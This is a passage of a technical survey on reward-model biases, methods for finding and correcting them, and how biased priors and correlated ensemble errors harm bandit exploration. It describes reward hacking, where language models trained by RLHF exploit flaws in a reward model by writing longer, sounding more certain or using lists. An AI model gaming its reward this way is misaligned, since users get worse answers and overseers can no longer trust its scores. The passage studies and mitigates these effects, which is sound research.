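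A single edit gained 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points on three benchmarks when the direction came from the covariance, but only about half a point on each when it was the direction that the encoder itself associates with an attribute. Finding where a network represents length is apparently not enough to find the direction through which length affects the reward.

The developers set the strength λ to the value that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on about 13,000 held-out pairs by more than two points, a limit they chose in advance. For a new dataset, the method selects edits based on which attributes the scores depend on there. This requires responses and scores but no preference labels, and 200 examples led to the same choice as the full dataset in 97% of trials.

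With up to four edits combined, average accuracy over five reward models rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on RM-Bench-Hard, from 67.0% to 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench, and from 32.8% to 50.8% on Arena-StyleConflict. The authors built Arena-StyleConflict from 1,000 pairs in which people preferred the shorter response, so a rule that always picks the shorter one would score 100%. Gains on it show that editing weakened the preference for longer responses, but not that the reward models judge quality better.

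Training language models on the edited rewards is a stronger test. The authors did this with one reward model and two small language models, and had Claude Sonnet 5 judge the results. Compared with training on the original rewards, unnecessary verbosity fell in both models. Quality rose from 4.29 to 4.53 out of 10 in one and barely changed in the other. Sycophancy also fell. This seems to conflict with the failure that Fein and colleagues report, but the two tests measure different things. A judge looking for excessive agreement may not notice if the model has also become less willing to agree with users who are right.

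Some errors may arise before the last layer. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, therefore act on individual neurons throughout the network. They take 500 examples from RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, and measure five features of each response: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text, and word overlap with the prompt. They find the neurons whose activations correlate most strongly with each feature, and from then on fix those neurons at their median activation, m*. The model then compares responses 1 and 2 by

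r(y₁, m*) − r(y₂, m*)

The method estimates how the scores would differ if the two responses were alike in the five features. It changes less than 2% of the neurons, most of them in early layers, and requires a search for how many neurons to fix for each feature.

Fixing neurons caused almost no loss of accuracy, but it also had little effect. Overall accuracy on RewardBench rose from 89.0% to 89.1% for one reward model and from 86.7% to 86.8% for the other. Subtracting a small penalty for every character raised the second model's accuracy to 89.7%. On pairs where the better response was the shorter one, the penalty raised that model's accuracy from 77.9% to 85.1%, while fixing neurons raised it to 78.0%. But on the part of RM-Bench where the better response is also the more elaborately styled one, the penalty lowered accuracy from 88.4% to 82.4%, while fixing neurons raised it slightly.

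The neuron method looked better when Shinoda and colleagues used the reward models to label training data for Llama-3-8B. With both reward models, it raised the resulting model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, with or without adjustment for length. The length penalty raised only the length-adjusted rate.

Correcting for one feature can also make another matter more. In the neuron experiments, accuracy fell slightly on pairs where the better response had fewer paragraphs, although paragraph breaks were among the features the method was supposed to neutralise. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), which shares several authors with *One Bias After Another*, argues that correcting a single bias redirects optimisation pressure. A language model that can no longer raise its score by writing more may raise it by sounding more certain, and the correction would still appear successful in a test that measures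 only length.

### Searching for biases nobody has listed

All of these corrections require someone to suspect a specific bias first. For example, someone has to suspect that a reward model favours bold text before anyone can count asterisks or write example pairs. If a reward model for headlines underrates questions and nobody has thought of questions as a category, none of these methods will correct the error.

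*BiasScope* (2026) automatically extends the list for LLMs that judge responses directly. It starts with a library of known biases and uses them to alter test responses. The judge explains its mistaken verdicts, and a second model proposes further biases from the results. A proposed bias is added to the library only if it is new and a further round of altered responses confirms it. The search repeats with the larger library.

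*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for trained reward models. A language model, the explainer, reads two responses that the reward model has scored and proposes concrete behaviours that might explain the difference in score. In a counterfactual test of each proposal, another language model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. Both edits change as little else as possible. The explainer learns to make better proposals from those that pass in both directions.

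This training helped, but the proposals remain unreliable. For one reward model, the share of proposals that passed both tests rose from 32% to 48%, compared with 36% for GPT-4o without such training. Across three reward models and three explainers, the share was always below half, so developers still need to run the counterfactual tests on each proposal.

He and colleagues identified six suspicious behaviours from 50 response pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B. Some refine familiar biases, such as padding and assertive wording, while others are less obvious, such as repeating the user's details back to them, mentioning uses that nobody asked about, or adding a precise-looking margin of uncertainty. Together with the penalty for "I'm not entirely sure", the last behaviour suggests that a reward model can give higher scores to doubt expressed in numbers even though it lowers them for doubt expressed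 in words.

To remove the biases, the authors write these behaviours into the worse response of existing preference pairs and fine-tune the reward model on the edited pairs. This requires human preference data, a language model to do the rewriting, and a filter to confirm that the better response is still better. They also fine-tune a control version on the same amount of ordinary preference data.

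| Reward model | RewardHackBench: original | Ordinary data | Targeted data | JudgeBench: original | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% | 58.6% | 60.3% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% | 63.5% | 62.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% | 70.7% | 70.3% |

RewardHackBench tests resistance to superficial tricks, and JudgeBench tests general ability. More than half of the improvement on RewardHackBench came from ordinary data. The discovered behaviours added about three points for the first two models and less than half a point for the third. General accuracy changed by −1.3 to +1.7 points.

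It is hard to judge how far the search goes beyond known biases, because He and colleagues included two collections of reward-hacking examples in the explainer's training data to widen its coverage. Someone also has to decide which behaviours are biases, because a counterfactual test can show that a behaviour changes the score but not whether it should. For instance, RM-Mistral-7B gives higher scores to explanations in ordered steps, and He and colleagues regard that ordering as a real improvement in quality. They used a language model to sort the candidates, and that model may have systematic biases of its own.

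The search also starts from differences between scores, so it is poorly suited to finding features that a reward model ignores. For example, the headline model that cannot distinguish questions from statements would give a statement the same score after it was rewritten as a question, so no explanation of the model's scores would mention questions.

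## What does exploration do when it confuses bias with uncertainty?

Developers will miss some biases and leave others in place because they decide that removing them would reduce accuracy too much. How much the remaining biases harm an exploration method depends on whether the reported uncertainty is too small or includes error that observing outcomes cannot reduce.

### The same bias at two sample sizes

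Consider another pair of articles. The site has shown article A often enough to establish that its click rate is 0.5. Article B is new and has a true click rate of 0.6, but a language model predicts 0.4. The site's operators enter this prediction as pseudo-observations and must choose how many to use.

With 40 pseudo-observations (16 clicks and 24 non-clicks), Thompson sampling draws B's rate from a distribution with mean 0.4 and standard deviation √(0.4 × 0.6 / 40) = 0.077. The draw exceeds 0.5 in about 10% of early rounds, and the site shows B in those rounds. Readers click on B at a rate of 0.6. After 40 showings, B has 16 + 24 = 40 clicks in 80 observations, so its estimate has risen to 0.5 and the site shows both articles equally often. If clicks arrive at exactly the true rate, reaching this point takes about 170 rounds and loses the site about 13 clicks.

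With 400 pseudo-observations, the standard deviation is 0.024, so 0.5 is more than four standard deviations above the mean. By a normal approximation, the chance of showing B in a given round falls to roughly 1 in 40,000. Over 10,000 rounds, the site will most likely never show B and will lose 1,000 clicks as a result. Raising the estimate to 0.5 would require showing B 400 times, which at these odds would take more than half a million rounds.

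In both cases the prediction is 0.2 too low. The only difference is how many observations the site pretended to have, and it had none. With N pseudo-observations, the initial chance of showing B is about

Φ(−0.1 · √N / 0.49)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and 0.49 is the standard deviation of a single click at a rate of 0.4. Ten times as many pseudo-observations put the threshold about three times as many standard deviations away, and the normal distribution has very little weight that far out.

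A UCB rule can stop exploring altogether. Suppose the bonus is two standard deviations. With 40 pseudo-observations, B's average plus its bonus is 0.40 + 0.15 = 0.55, so the site shows B. With 400, the sum is 0.45 and the site never shows B, because an unseen article's average and bonus don't change. Even with 40 pseudo-observations, there is a 1% chance that B starts with five non-clicks in a row, after which the site would never show it again. With Slivkins's wider radius, √(2 ln T / n) with T = 10,000, the site still shows B at 400 pseudo-observations but not at 2,000. Some versions of the rule replace T with the current round number, so the bonus of a neglected article slowly grows. With 4,000 pseudo-observations, the site would then first show B after about 500 million rounds.

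Overestimating B does less damage than underestimating it. Suppose B's true rate is 0.4 and the language model predicts 0.6, again with 400 pseudo-observations. The site shows B almost every time, and after 400 showings the estimate is down to 0.5. The site has lost about 40 clicks by then, and B's share keeps falling. The overestimate gets corrected because it leads the site to show B, which an underestimate would prevent. Fein and colleagues found that all five of their reward models penalize answers that begin with "I'm not entirely sure", so the models underestimate such answers when they are good. An explorer that trusts such a model too much will rarely ask anyone about hedged answers.

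### An error that more visits cannot reduce

The opposite confusion arises when the explorer goes wherever the expected error is largest. For example, there might be two regions of headlines. In the first, the model cannot represent what readers like, and its error stays at 0.3 no matter how many outcomes the explorer collects. In the second, the error is 0.5/√n after n visits.

| Visits to the second region | Error there | Error in the first region | Next visit |
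|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | Second |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.30 | Second |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.30 | First, from now on |

After three visits to the second region, the explorer moves to the first and stays there permanently. With 100 visits, the error in the second region would have been 0.05.

The same thing can happen when the goal is reward. Suppose a UCB rule compares two responses whose predicted rewards are both correct. The worse response has a reward of 0.4 and a bonus stuck at 0.3, perhaps because the bonus includes rater noise. The better one has a reward of 0.6 and a bonus of 0.5/√n, where n is the number of times it has been shown. After it has been shown 26 times, its reward plus bonus falls below 0.7, and the rule picks the worse response in every later round. Each of those rounds adds 0.2 to regret, so regret again grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

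*DEUP* (Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021) deliberately includes bias in its uncertainty estimate, because ensemble disagreement leaves it out. The method trains a second model to predict the main model's errors on outcomes outside its training data, then subtracts an estimate of the noise. During exploration, it tests the current model on each new outcome before adding that outcome to the training data. In one demonstration, the researchers fitted a Gaussian process, a model that returns a curve with an uncertainty band, to points at the two ends of an interval. The true curve fell outside the band in the middle. A second fit with five more points had almost no band anywhere, but the error predictor still indicated uncertainty in the middle.

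Lahlou and colleagues argue that an explorer can use this information because a neural network's effective capacity depends on its training data, so new outcomes from a badly fitted region may let the network fit that region better. This condition fails in the example with two regions. It also fails for a reward model with a fixed embedding and a linear head if the embedding lacks the relevant feature. When Lahlou and colleagues have no estimate of the noise to subtract, they set it to zero. This is harmless if all options are about equally noisy, but otherwise it leads the explorer to favor the noisy ones.

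An explorer that compared how much the next visit would reduce the error in each region would not get stuck visiting the first. After three visits to the second region, a fourth reduces the error there from 0.29 to 0.25, while another visit to the first region doesn't reduce its error at all. But the explorer has to learn this from how the errors changed over earlier visits, because a single error measurement doesn't show whether more visits would help.

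### How much a wrong prior costs

Thompson sampling is guaranteed low average regret when its prior, the distribution it starts from, is right. *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2013) cites a result by Russo and Van Roy that, for any prior, Thompson sampling's Bayesian regret over T rounds with K options is at most 5√(TK log T). Bayesian regret is an average over problems drawn from that same prior, so the guarantee assumes that problems occur in the proportions the prior gives.

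In *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (2015), Liu and Li drop this assumption in a setting with two options and two candidate descriptions of their rewards, one of which is true. If the prior gives the true description a small probability p, regret after T rounds grows no faster than √(T/p), up to constants, and it grows that fast in the worst case. A prior that gives the truth a 1% chance thus multiplies the √T rate by ten. The average regret per round still goes to zero.

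This reassurance depends on p staying fixed while T grows. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) gives an example in which p shrinks as T grows. Safe options give a reward of 1/2. A risky option may give 3/4, but the prior probability of that is only 1/T². The chance that Thompson sampling ever tries a risky option in T rounds is then on the order of 1/T, and whenever a good one exists, the learner loses about 1/4 per round. For T = 10,000, the prior probability that a given risky option is good is one in 100 million. Such a small probability need not be contrived. In the example with articles A and B, about 760 pseudo-observations are enough to make the prior chance that B is better equally small.

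Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, look at short horizons instead. They describe a news site with a new reader, who sees only a few recommendations before leaving. They prove that, over H rounds, Thompson sampling with a wrong prior earns at most

2 · H² · ε · B

less than it would with the right one. Here B is the largest possible difference between the options' mean rewards, and ε is the total variation distance between the priors, meaning the largest difference in the probability they give to any event.

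The bound grows with H² because H enters in two steps. The wrong prior changes each choice with a probability of at most 2ε on average, so the chance that the two learners choose differently at some point in H rounds is at most 2Hε. Once they have, the learner with the wrong prior can lose up to B in each of H rounds. With ten recommendations and ε = 0.01, the bound is 2 clicks out of 10. With 100 recommendations, it is 200 clicks out of 100, which is no guarantee. The paper also constructs priors for which the loss is about H²ε/2, in problems with far more options than rounds.

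The bound is useful for priors that are slightly wrong, but a confident prediction of 0.4 for an article with a rate of 0.6 is a larger error than that. The bound also weakens for more optimistic samplers. If the learner draws k plausible reward functions and picks the option with the highest value in any of them, the bound is k times as large.

The paper's simulations show that a prior needs to capture the variances and correlations of rewards as well as their averages. In one simulation, a learner faced a series of problems, each with six options, correlated rewards and ten rounds. A version that learned only each option's average reward from earlier problems soon beat a learner with a standard prior, but it levelled off far below a version that also learned the variances and correlations. After enough training problems, this second version performed about as well as a learner with the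 correct prior.

### Sampling too widely or too narrowly

A correct prior does not help if the learner then samples from the wrong distribution. This matters in practice because large models have no exact posterior to sample from, and an ensemble only approximates one. Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, illustrate this with two options whose average rewards are 0.6 and 0.5, but which the learner initially expects to be 0.1 and 0.9. In each round, the learner either samples from the exact posterior or first multiplies the posterior's standard deviation by 4.5 or 0.3. Over 100 rounds and 1,000 simulations, both distorted versions had more regret than the exact one. The wide version kept trying the worse option after the evidence showed it was worse, and the narrow version committed to that option.

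Phan and colleagues prove that even a small error in every round can cause linear regret. They measure the error with α-divergences, a family of measures in which α determines which kinds of mismatch count most.

For α above 0, the approximation can be very close to the posterior and still leave a fixed probability on the worse option. At α = 1, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, an error of 0.1 means the learner can pick the worse option in 9.5% of rounds indefinitely. If that option yields 0.1 fewer clicks per round, the learner loses about 95 clicks in 10,000 rounds. For α below 1, the approximation can also put no probability on the better option. If outcomes from the worse option carry no information about which option is better, the posterior never improves, and the approximation stays within its permitted error.

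The remedy for narrow sampling is forced exploration, in which the learner picks an option at random with probability p_t in round t. This probability shrinks to zero, but slowly enough that its sum over all rounds is infinite, as with p_t = 1/t. Phan and colleagues prove that when α is 0 or less, forced exploration drives the average loss per round to zero, even if the permitted error is large. In their simulations, it lowered the regret of the narrow sampler and of small ensembles. It did not help the wide sampler, which already had plenty of data but did not use it.

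The proof assumes that the posterior would find the best option given enough outcomes from each. It also applies only in the long run, which can be impractically long. Over 10,000 rounds, a rate of 1/t produces about ten random picks, five of them of article B. Against 400 pseudo-observations, five real ones barely change the estimate. About 800 random picks at the start would be enough to raise it to 0.5. The site would lose about 40 clicks on those picks whichever article is better, compared with 1,000 if it never explores.

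### When the model cannot fit the truth

Forced exploration corrects a wrong prior because enough outcomes eventually outweigh it. But if no setting of the model's parameters is right, the model may have nothing correct to converge to.

Suppose the true click rates are 0.6 for A and 0.7 for B, and the site considers only two models. Model 1 predicts 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, so it favours A. Model 2 predicts 0.5 for A and 0.7 for B, so it favours B. Whichever option the site shows, the clicks match the model that favours that option, so the site shows it more. Which option the site settles on depends on luck in the early rounds, and if it settles on A, it loses an average of 0.1 clicks per round.

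*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) calls this case self-confirming and fully classifies Thompson sampling's long-run behaviour with two options. In the self-defeating case, each option's outcomes count against the model that recommends it, so the learner switches between the options indefinitely. In a third case, all outcomes favour the same model, so the learner settles on that model even if it recommends the worse option. When both models recommend the same option, the learner takes it. Regret disappears only where learning happens to push beliefs towards the model that recommends the better option.

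Most other theory concerns linear models, which predict reward as a weighted sum of d features, and assumes that the prediction error of the best weights never exceeds some ε. *Misspecified Linear Bandits* (2017) proves that any method with the best possible regret on perfectly linear problems, about d√T after T rounds, must have regret that grows linearly with T on some misspecified problem. The hard problems are those where only a few options depart from the model. A method learns quickly by using the features to avoid trying every option, so it cannot also find the one option to which the features don't apply. If the departures are large and spread over many options, the paper's own method can detect them and switch to treating each option separately.

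With a suitably modified confidence band, a linear UCB rule achieves regret of about

d√T + ε√d · T

according to *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025), which credits the result to Lattimore and colleagues. *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability* (2023) cites the same rate for Gaussian processes with a linear kernel. The second term is a loss in every round that never goes away. Leaving out constants and logarithms, 26 features and an ε of 0.01 give 0.05 per round. For an embedding with 4,096 coordinates it is 0.64 per round, which means very little when rewards lie between 0 and 1. These are worst cases, but they offer little comfort to someone who puts a linear head on a language model.

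Misspecification can also be harmless. The two papers on no-regret bandits allow large errors for poor options as long as the error shrinks for options close to the best. Under that condition, the regret of linear UCB has no linear term. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (2023) reaches a similar result for problems in which the fitted model ranks the best option first whatever mix of options supplied the data. For example, if the true rates are 0.7 for questions and 0.2 for statements, a headline model that predicts 0.50 and 0.40 is badly wrong but still leads the site to choose questions, while the earlier model that predicts 0.45 for both does not.

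### Adding a bonus for misspecification

If developers can bound the bias by some ε, they can widen the confidence interval by that amount. *Smooth Bandit Optimization* (2020) does this for a linear method and proves regret of about d√T + ε·d·T. The unmodified method does worse under misspecification. The algorithm takes ε as an input, so developers have to know it in advance.

In the example with 400 pseudo-observations, suppose the developers know that the language model is never wrong by more than 0.2. Adding a misspecification bonus of 0.2 to the two standard deviations raises B's sum from 0.45 to 0.65, so the site shows B. But if B's true rate is 0.4, a constant bonus keeps its sum above 0.6 forever. The bonus that corrected the first confusion then causes the second, and the site loses 0.1 per round on an article it has already measured thoroughly.

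With pseudo-observations there is a way out, because B's own clicks gradually dilute the prediction. After k showings, the prediction makes up 400/(400 + k) of the estimate, so the remaining bias is at most

0.2 × 400 / (400 + k)

and the bonus can shrink accordingly. If clicks arrive at the true rate, the site gives up on a B with a rate of 0.4 after about 730 showings, having lost 73 clicks, and it never gives up on a B with a rate of 0.6. Another approach is to reduce the number of pseudo-observations when predictions turn out badly, as Pershin and colleagues do.

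The shrinking bonus does not work for a model that fits B and many other articles with the same few parameters. More clicks on B may not bring the model's prediction for B closer to the truth, so the limit on the bias stays at 0.2. The site would need a separate estimate, either for B or for question headlines as a group, that B's clicks could update directly.

### Misleading labels

A language model can also explore by itself, choosing options from a written description. It doesn't give an uncertainty estimate, but its choices show how strong its expectations are. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested three language models on a problem with three options, which gave rewards of 75, 50 and 25. In the condition described below, the rewards had no noise, so trying each option once was enough to find the best.

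They varied only the options' names, which were ranks such as "Highest" and "Lowest", descriptions that rely on world knowledge, words with positive or negative associations, or random strings. The best option had the most promising name in the helpful version and swapped names with the worst option in the misleading version. The table shows regret on a clothing recommendation task, from 0 (always choosing the best option) to 1 (always choosing the worst).

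| Chooser | Ranks, helpful | Ranks, misleading | Descriptions, helpful | Descriptions, misleading | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| UCB, which ignores names | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

When the rank names were misleading, OLMo chose the worst option every time. It was reasonable to expect "Highest" to give the largest reward, but the model never tried another option to check. Thompson sampling behaves the same way with a prior worth 400 pseudo-observations. When the names were accurate, the two larger open models did better than UCB because they skipped exploration that happened to be unnecessary. An evaluation that used only accurate names would therefore have missed the problem.

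Warning the models in the prompt that names may mislead usually lowered regret when the names were misleading and raised it when they weren't, though the size of the effect was inconsistent. The models also explored much more when the same options had rewards of −25, −50 and −75 instead of 75, 50 and 25, although subtracting 100 from every reward does not change which option is best.

Austin and colleagues ran each condition only ten times and say that firm statistical claims need more runs. Gemini matched UCB in most conditions and performed badly only with misleading descriptions in the clothing task, the most complex of the three scenarios. The experiment used no reward model, so it is evidence about how strong language models' expectations can be, not about the intervals a trained reward model would produce.

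### Wrong priors of different strengths

In *ParetoBandit*, Taberner-Miller (2026) separately varied the quality of a prior and its strength, meaning the number of observations the prior counts as. ParetoBandit uses a linear UCB rule with 26 features to send each prompt to one of three language models. It learns from a score for the answer, given by another language model, DeepSeek-R1, acting as a judge.

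The priors came from logged scores on earlier prompts, not from an LLM's predictions. One prior used the full log, and another used a random fifth of it. A third used only knowledge questions, and a fourth only maths problems. For the last, Taberner-Miller swapped the scores of the best and worst models, so the prior confidently ranked them the wrong way round. The table gives median regret over 1,824 prompts and 20 random seeds, measured against the best model for each prompt. The best version without a prior had a median regret of 78.2.

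| Prior strength | Full log | Inverted |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65.2 | 78.2 |
| 100 | 61.9 | 89.9 |
| 1,000 | 55.5 | 106.9 |

Increasing the strength made the good prior more helpful and the inverted one more harmful. The inverted prior was harmless at a strength of 10 but raised regret by 37% at 1,000. Priors built from a single subject helped at every strength, even the one from maths problems, on which the three models score about equally well. A prior built from a random fifth of the log did as well as one built from the whole log, so a representative sample mattered more than a large one. Taberner-Miller concludes that a prior does harm only when it is actively wrong, and recommends a strength of 10 when its quality is unknown.

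However, two features of ParetoBandit limit the damage in this test. It gradually discounts old data, so a prior keeps only about 5% of its weight after 1,000 rounds. It also raises the bonus of models it has not used for a while. A learner without these features would take longer to correct a wrong prior.

The inverted prior is also a fairly mild error. It overrates Llama-3.1-8B (average score 0.793), but using the model corrects the estimate. It underrates Gemini-2.5-Pro (0.932), but Mistral-Large scores 0.923, and the prior rates Mistral about correctly. A router that never tried Gemini again would therefore lose very little. By the paper's averages, always using Mistral would give a regret of about 73, which is lower than the median without a prior. A pessimistic prior about an option with no close substitute, like article B, would be a harder test.

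## Do ensembles notice an error that all their members share?

The harm a wrong prediction does depends on how much weight it carries as evidence. For a trained reward model, an ensemble usually determines that weight, because the disagreement between its members sets the width of the interval around the prediction. An error that all members share exactly does not affect their disagreement. Real members share their errors only partly, to an extent that depends on how the developers built them.

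### What the members have in common

Developers usually make an ensemble by fine-tuning one pretrained language model several times on the same preference data. They change only the random seed, which sets the starting weights of the new head and the order of the training examples. They can add variety by bootstrapping, which gives each member its own random sample of the data. Two other designs use less compute because they train only a small part of each member. One trains several heads on a single frozen language model, and the other gives each member a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a fixed model. More expensive options are to pretrain a new base model for every member or to start from models that different companies built.

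| What differs between members | What they normally still share |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning seed | Base model and preference data |
| Bootstrapped data | Base model and the raters' habits |
| Heads on a frozen model | The embedding and preference data |
| LoRA adapters | Nearly all weights and preference data |
| Pretraining seed | Architecture, source of pretraining text, preference data |
| Model family | Preference data and probably much pretraining text |

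*RewardUQ* found that the size and initialisation of the reward model had the largest effect on performance.

### How much disagreement correlated errors produce

Consider each member's errors across many responses. Suppose they average zero and have variance s², and that any two members' errors have correlation r. At r = 0 the members err independently, and at r = 1 they make identical errors. For two members m and k,

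E[(e_m − e_k)²] = s² + s² − 2rs² = 2s²(1 − r)

The squared spread u² is half the average squared difference over all pairs of members, so

E[u²] = s²(1 − r)

The number of members, M, has dropped out. It does matter for the error of the ensemble's average prediction, which combines M variances of s² with M(M − 1) covariances of rs²:

E[(average e)²] = s²(r + (1 − r)/M)

Suppose each member's error has mean zero and standard deviation s, and the errors of any two members have correlation r. Adding members lowers the expected squared error of the ensemble's average towards rs² but never below it. With r = 0.8 and s = 1, the members' predictions have a spread of about √0.2 = 0.45, while the typical error of their average is 0.92 with five members and 0.90 with a hundred.

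| Correlation r | Reported spread | Error of the average, 5 members | Error of the average, 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

When the members' errors are independent, their spread is larger than the error of their average prediction, because averaging cancels errors that still show up as disagreement between members. In a large ensemble, the spread matches the error of the average when the correlation between members' errors is r = 0.5, and is too small when the correlation is higher.

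At r = 0.8, doubling every interval would make the typical width about right, but it would not help an exploration method choose where to look. If the shared part of the error is independent of the rest, it is no larger where the members disagree than where they agree, so a badly misjudged headline gets the same bonus as a well-judged one.

The developers also cannot work out r from the ensemble. A spread of 0.45 fits s = 0.45 with r = 0, s = 1 with r = 0.8, and s = 2 with r = 0.95, but the average of a very large ensemble would be off by about 0, 0.9 and 1.9 in these three cases.

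Adding members makes the estimated variance less erratic. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) gives the relative error of a variance estimated from M members as √(2/(M − 1)), which is about 71% for five members and 14% for a hundred. In the example, the estimate from a larger ensemble would be more reliably close to 0.2, but the squared error would still be 0.8.

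### Does disagreement track error?

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested this on reward models that predict which of two summaries people prefer. They copied one pretrained model with 417 million parameters, gave each copy a new final layer, and fine-tuned all the weights. Each ensemble member trained on its own random half of the comparisons.

They first used the ensemble to choose data. Each selection rule could select 4,096 comparisons for humans to judge from a pool of about 93,000 comparisons of Reddit post summaries, picking each one from 16 drawn at random. One rule picked the comparison whose predicted probability was closest to 50%, another used Thompson sampling, and a third picked the comparison on which the members' probabilities varied most. Over five training seeds, none of these rules produced a significantly more accurate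 reward model than picking at random.

The 50% rule fails because human raters disagree much more about some pairs of summaries than about others, so the rule queries pairs whose labels are noisy. The other two rules use disagreement between ensemble members, so they should avoid this problem unless that disagreement is a poor guide to error.

Gleave and Irving trained an "oracle" reward model on the full human dataset and treated its probabilities as the truth. They drew new labels from the oracle, trained ensembles on a subset, and compared each ensemble's disagreement with its distance from the oracle's probabilities. The rank correlation was about 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42 members. The best ensemble's disagreement explained about 13% of the variance in error. Bootstrapping helped slightly, but the improvement was not statistically significant. The ensembles' averaged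 probabilities were still well calibrated, so good calibration did not guarantee a useful measure of what the model had yet to learn.

Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they all started from one pretrained model. They also suggested that ensembles of thousands might be good enough, since results improved with size. The formula above gives some reason to doubt this. The sampling error of the variance falls from 100% with three members to 22% with 42, so an ensemble of 42 already gets most of the benefit that size can provide.

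The experiment covered only summarisation, with models of at most 1.3 billion parameters, and the comparisons in the pool may have been about equally informative. But the oracle is itself a reward model, so any error it shares with the ensemble counts as correct, and the true link between disagreement and error could be weaker than 0.36.

### Penalising disagreement

Other researchers used disagreement between ensemble members as a warning of overoptimisation. When RLHF trains a language model to score well, the model finds responses that the reward model overrates, and beyond some point the score keeps rising while the real quality falls.

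In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tried to prevent this with five reward models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance. Suppose the correct reward for a response is 0. If four members give it 0 and the fifth gives it 5, the mean is 1, the minimum is 0, and the penalised mean with λ = 0.5 is −1. If all five give it 1, all three rules return 1.

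The preference labels came from a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters, which also scored the final results. The ensemble's members were much smaller, with 44 million parameters in the main experiments. In some runs, Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among raters.

When the ensemble picked the best of up to 12,500 responses, it improved the final gold score over a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Combining the members' scores by their minimum or penalised mean produced no overoptimisation. In reinforcement learning, these methods reduced overoptimisation but still needed a small penalty for drifting from the original language model. A single reward model needed a drift penalty 20 times as large, which reduced performance considerably. Adding members beyond four hardly improved the results.

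These conditions suit an ensemble. The gold model's scores define the truth, so its own biases cannot count as errors, and random label flips do not favour any kind of response. Human preference data, however, may be consistently biased towards, say, longer responses, and every member of the ensemble would learn that bias.

Eisenstein and colleagues therefore used human preferences for two of their three tasks. They also varied the pretraining by training five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and then fine-tuned each model five times for each task. The 25 reward models per task and size were almost equally accurate on ordinary held-out data. On the summarisation task, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

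The reward models differed much more on responses that one of them had selected. When one model picked the best of several responses, models from the same pretraining run also rated its pick highly, but models from other pretraining runs rated it much lower. When choosing among 16 responses, two models from different runs picked different ones more than half the time.

Ensembles with different pretraining seeds also worked better. Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger reward model to measure how often the chosen summary beat one from the starting language model. The win rate was 85.3% for the average single model, 87.3% for an ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds, and 90% for one with different pretraining seeds. Because the larger reward model was trained on the same preferences, they also used a separate prompted language model as a judge. Its ratings confirmed the advantage of ensembles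 but showed more overoptimisation in reinforcement learning.

Some errors remained even when the ensemble's members had different pretraining seeds. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of a chatbot's answers were lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied much more from the source. On the third task, which rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Training against single members of the ensemble led to mostly the same changes.

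The list habit is odd because the raters had shown no visible preference for lists. Eisenstein and colleagues think that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction on inputs far from the training data. They suggest that epistemic neural networks, which Asghari, Dwaracherla and their colleagues use for exploration, may have the same problem.

The reward models in these experiments stayed fixed while the language model exploited them. In exploration, a shared overestimate like this would do less damage, because querying lists would collect real choices that could correct the lists' scores.

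### Mixing model families

Varying the pretraining seed changes the base model but not its design or its sources of text. An ensemble that instead combines models from different companies should expose some inherited errors. For example, Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models keep different values after identical training, so an ensemble containing both would show disagreement. But reward models from three developers all penalized "I'm not entirely sure", so combining those models would not reveal that error.

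Most evidence on how similar models' errors are comes from directly prompted language models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed slightly more often. Accuracy had a larger effect, and more accurate models agreed more on their errors even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend among 130 models, counting only pairs from different developers.

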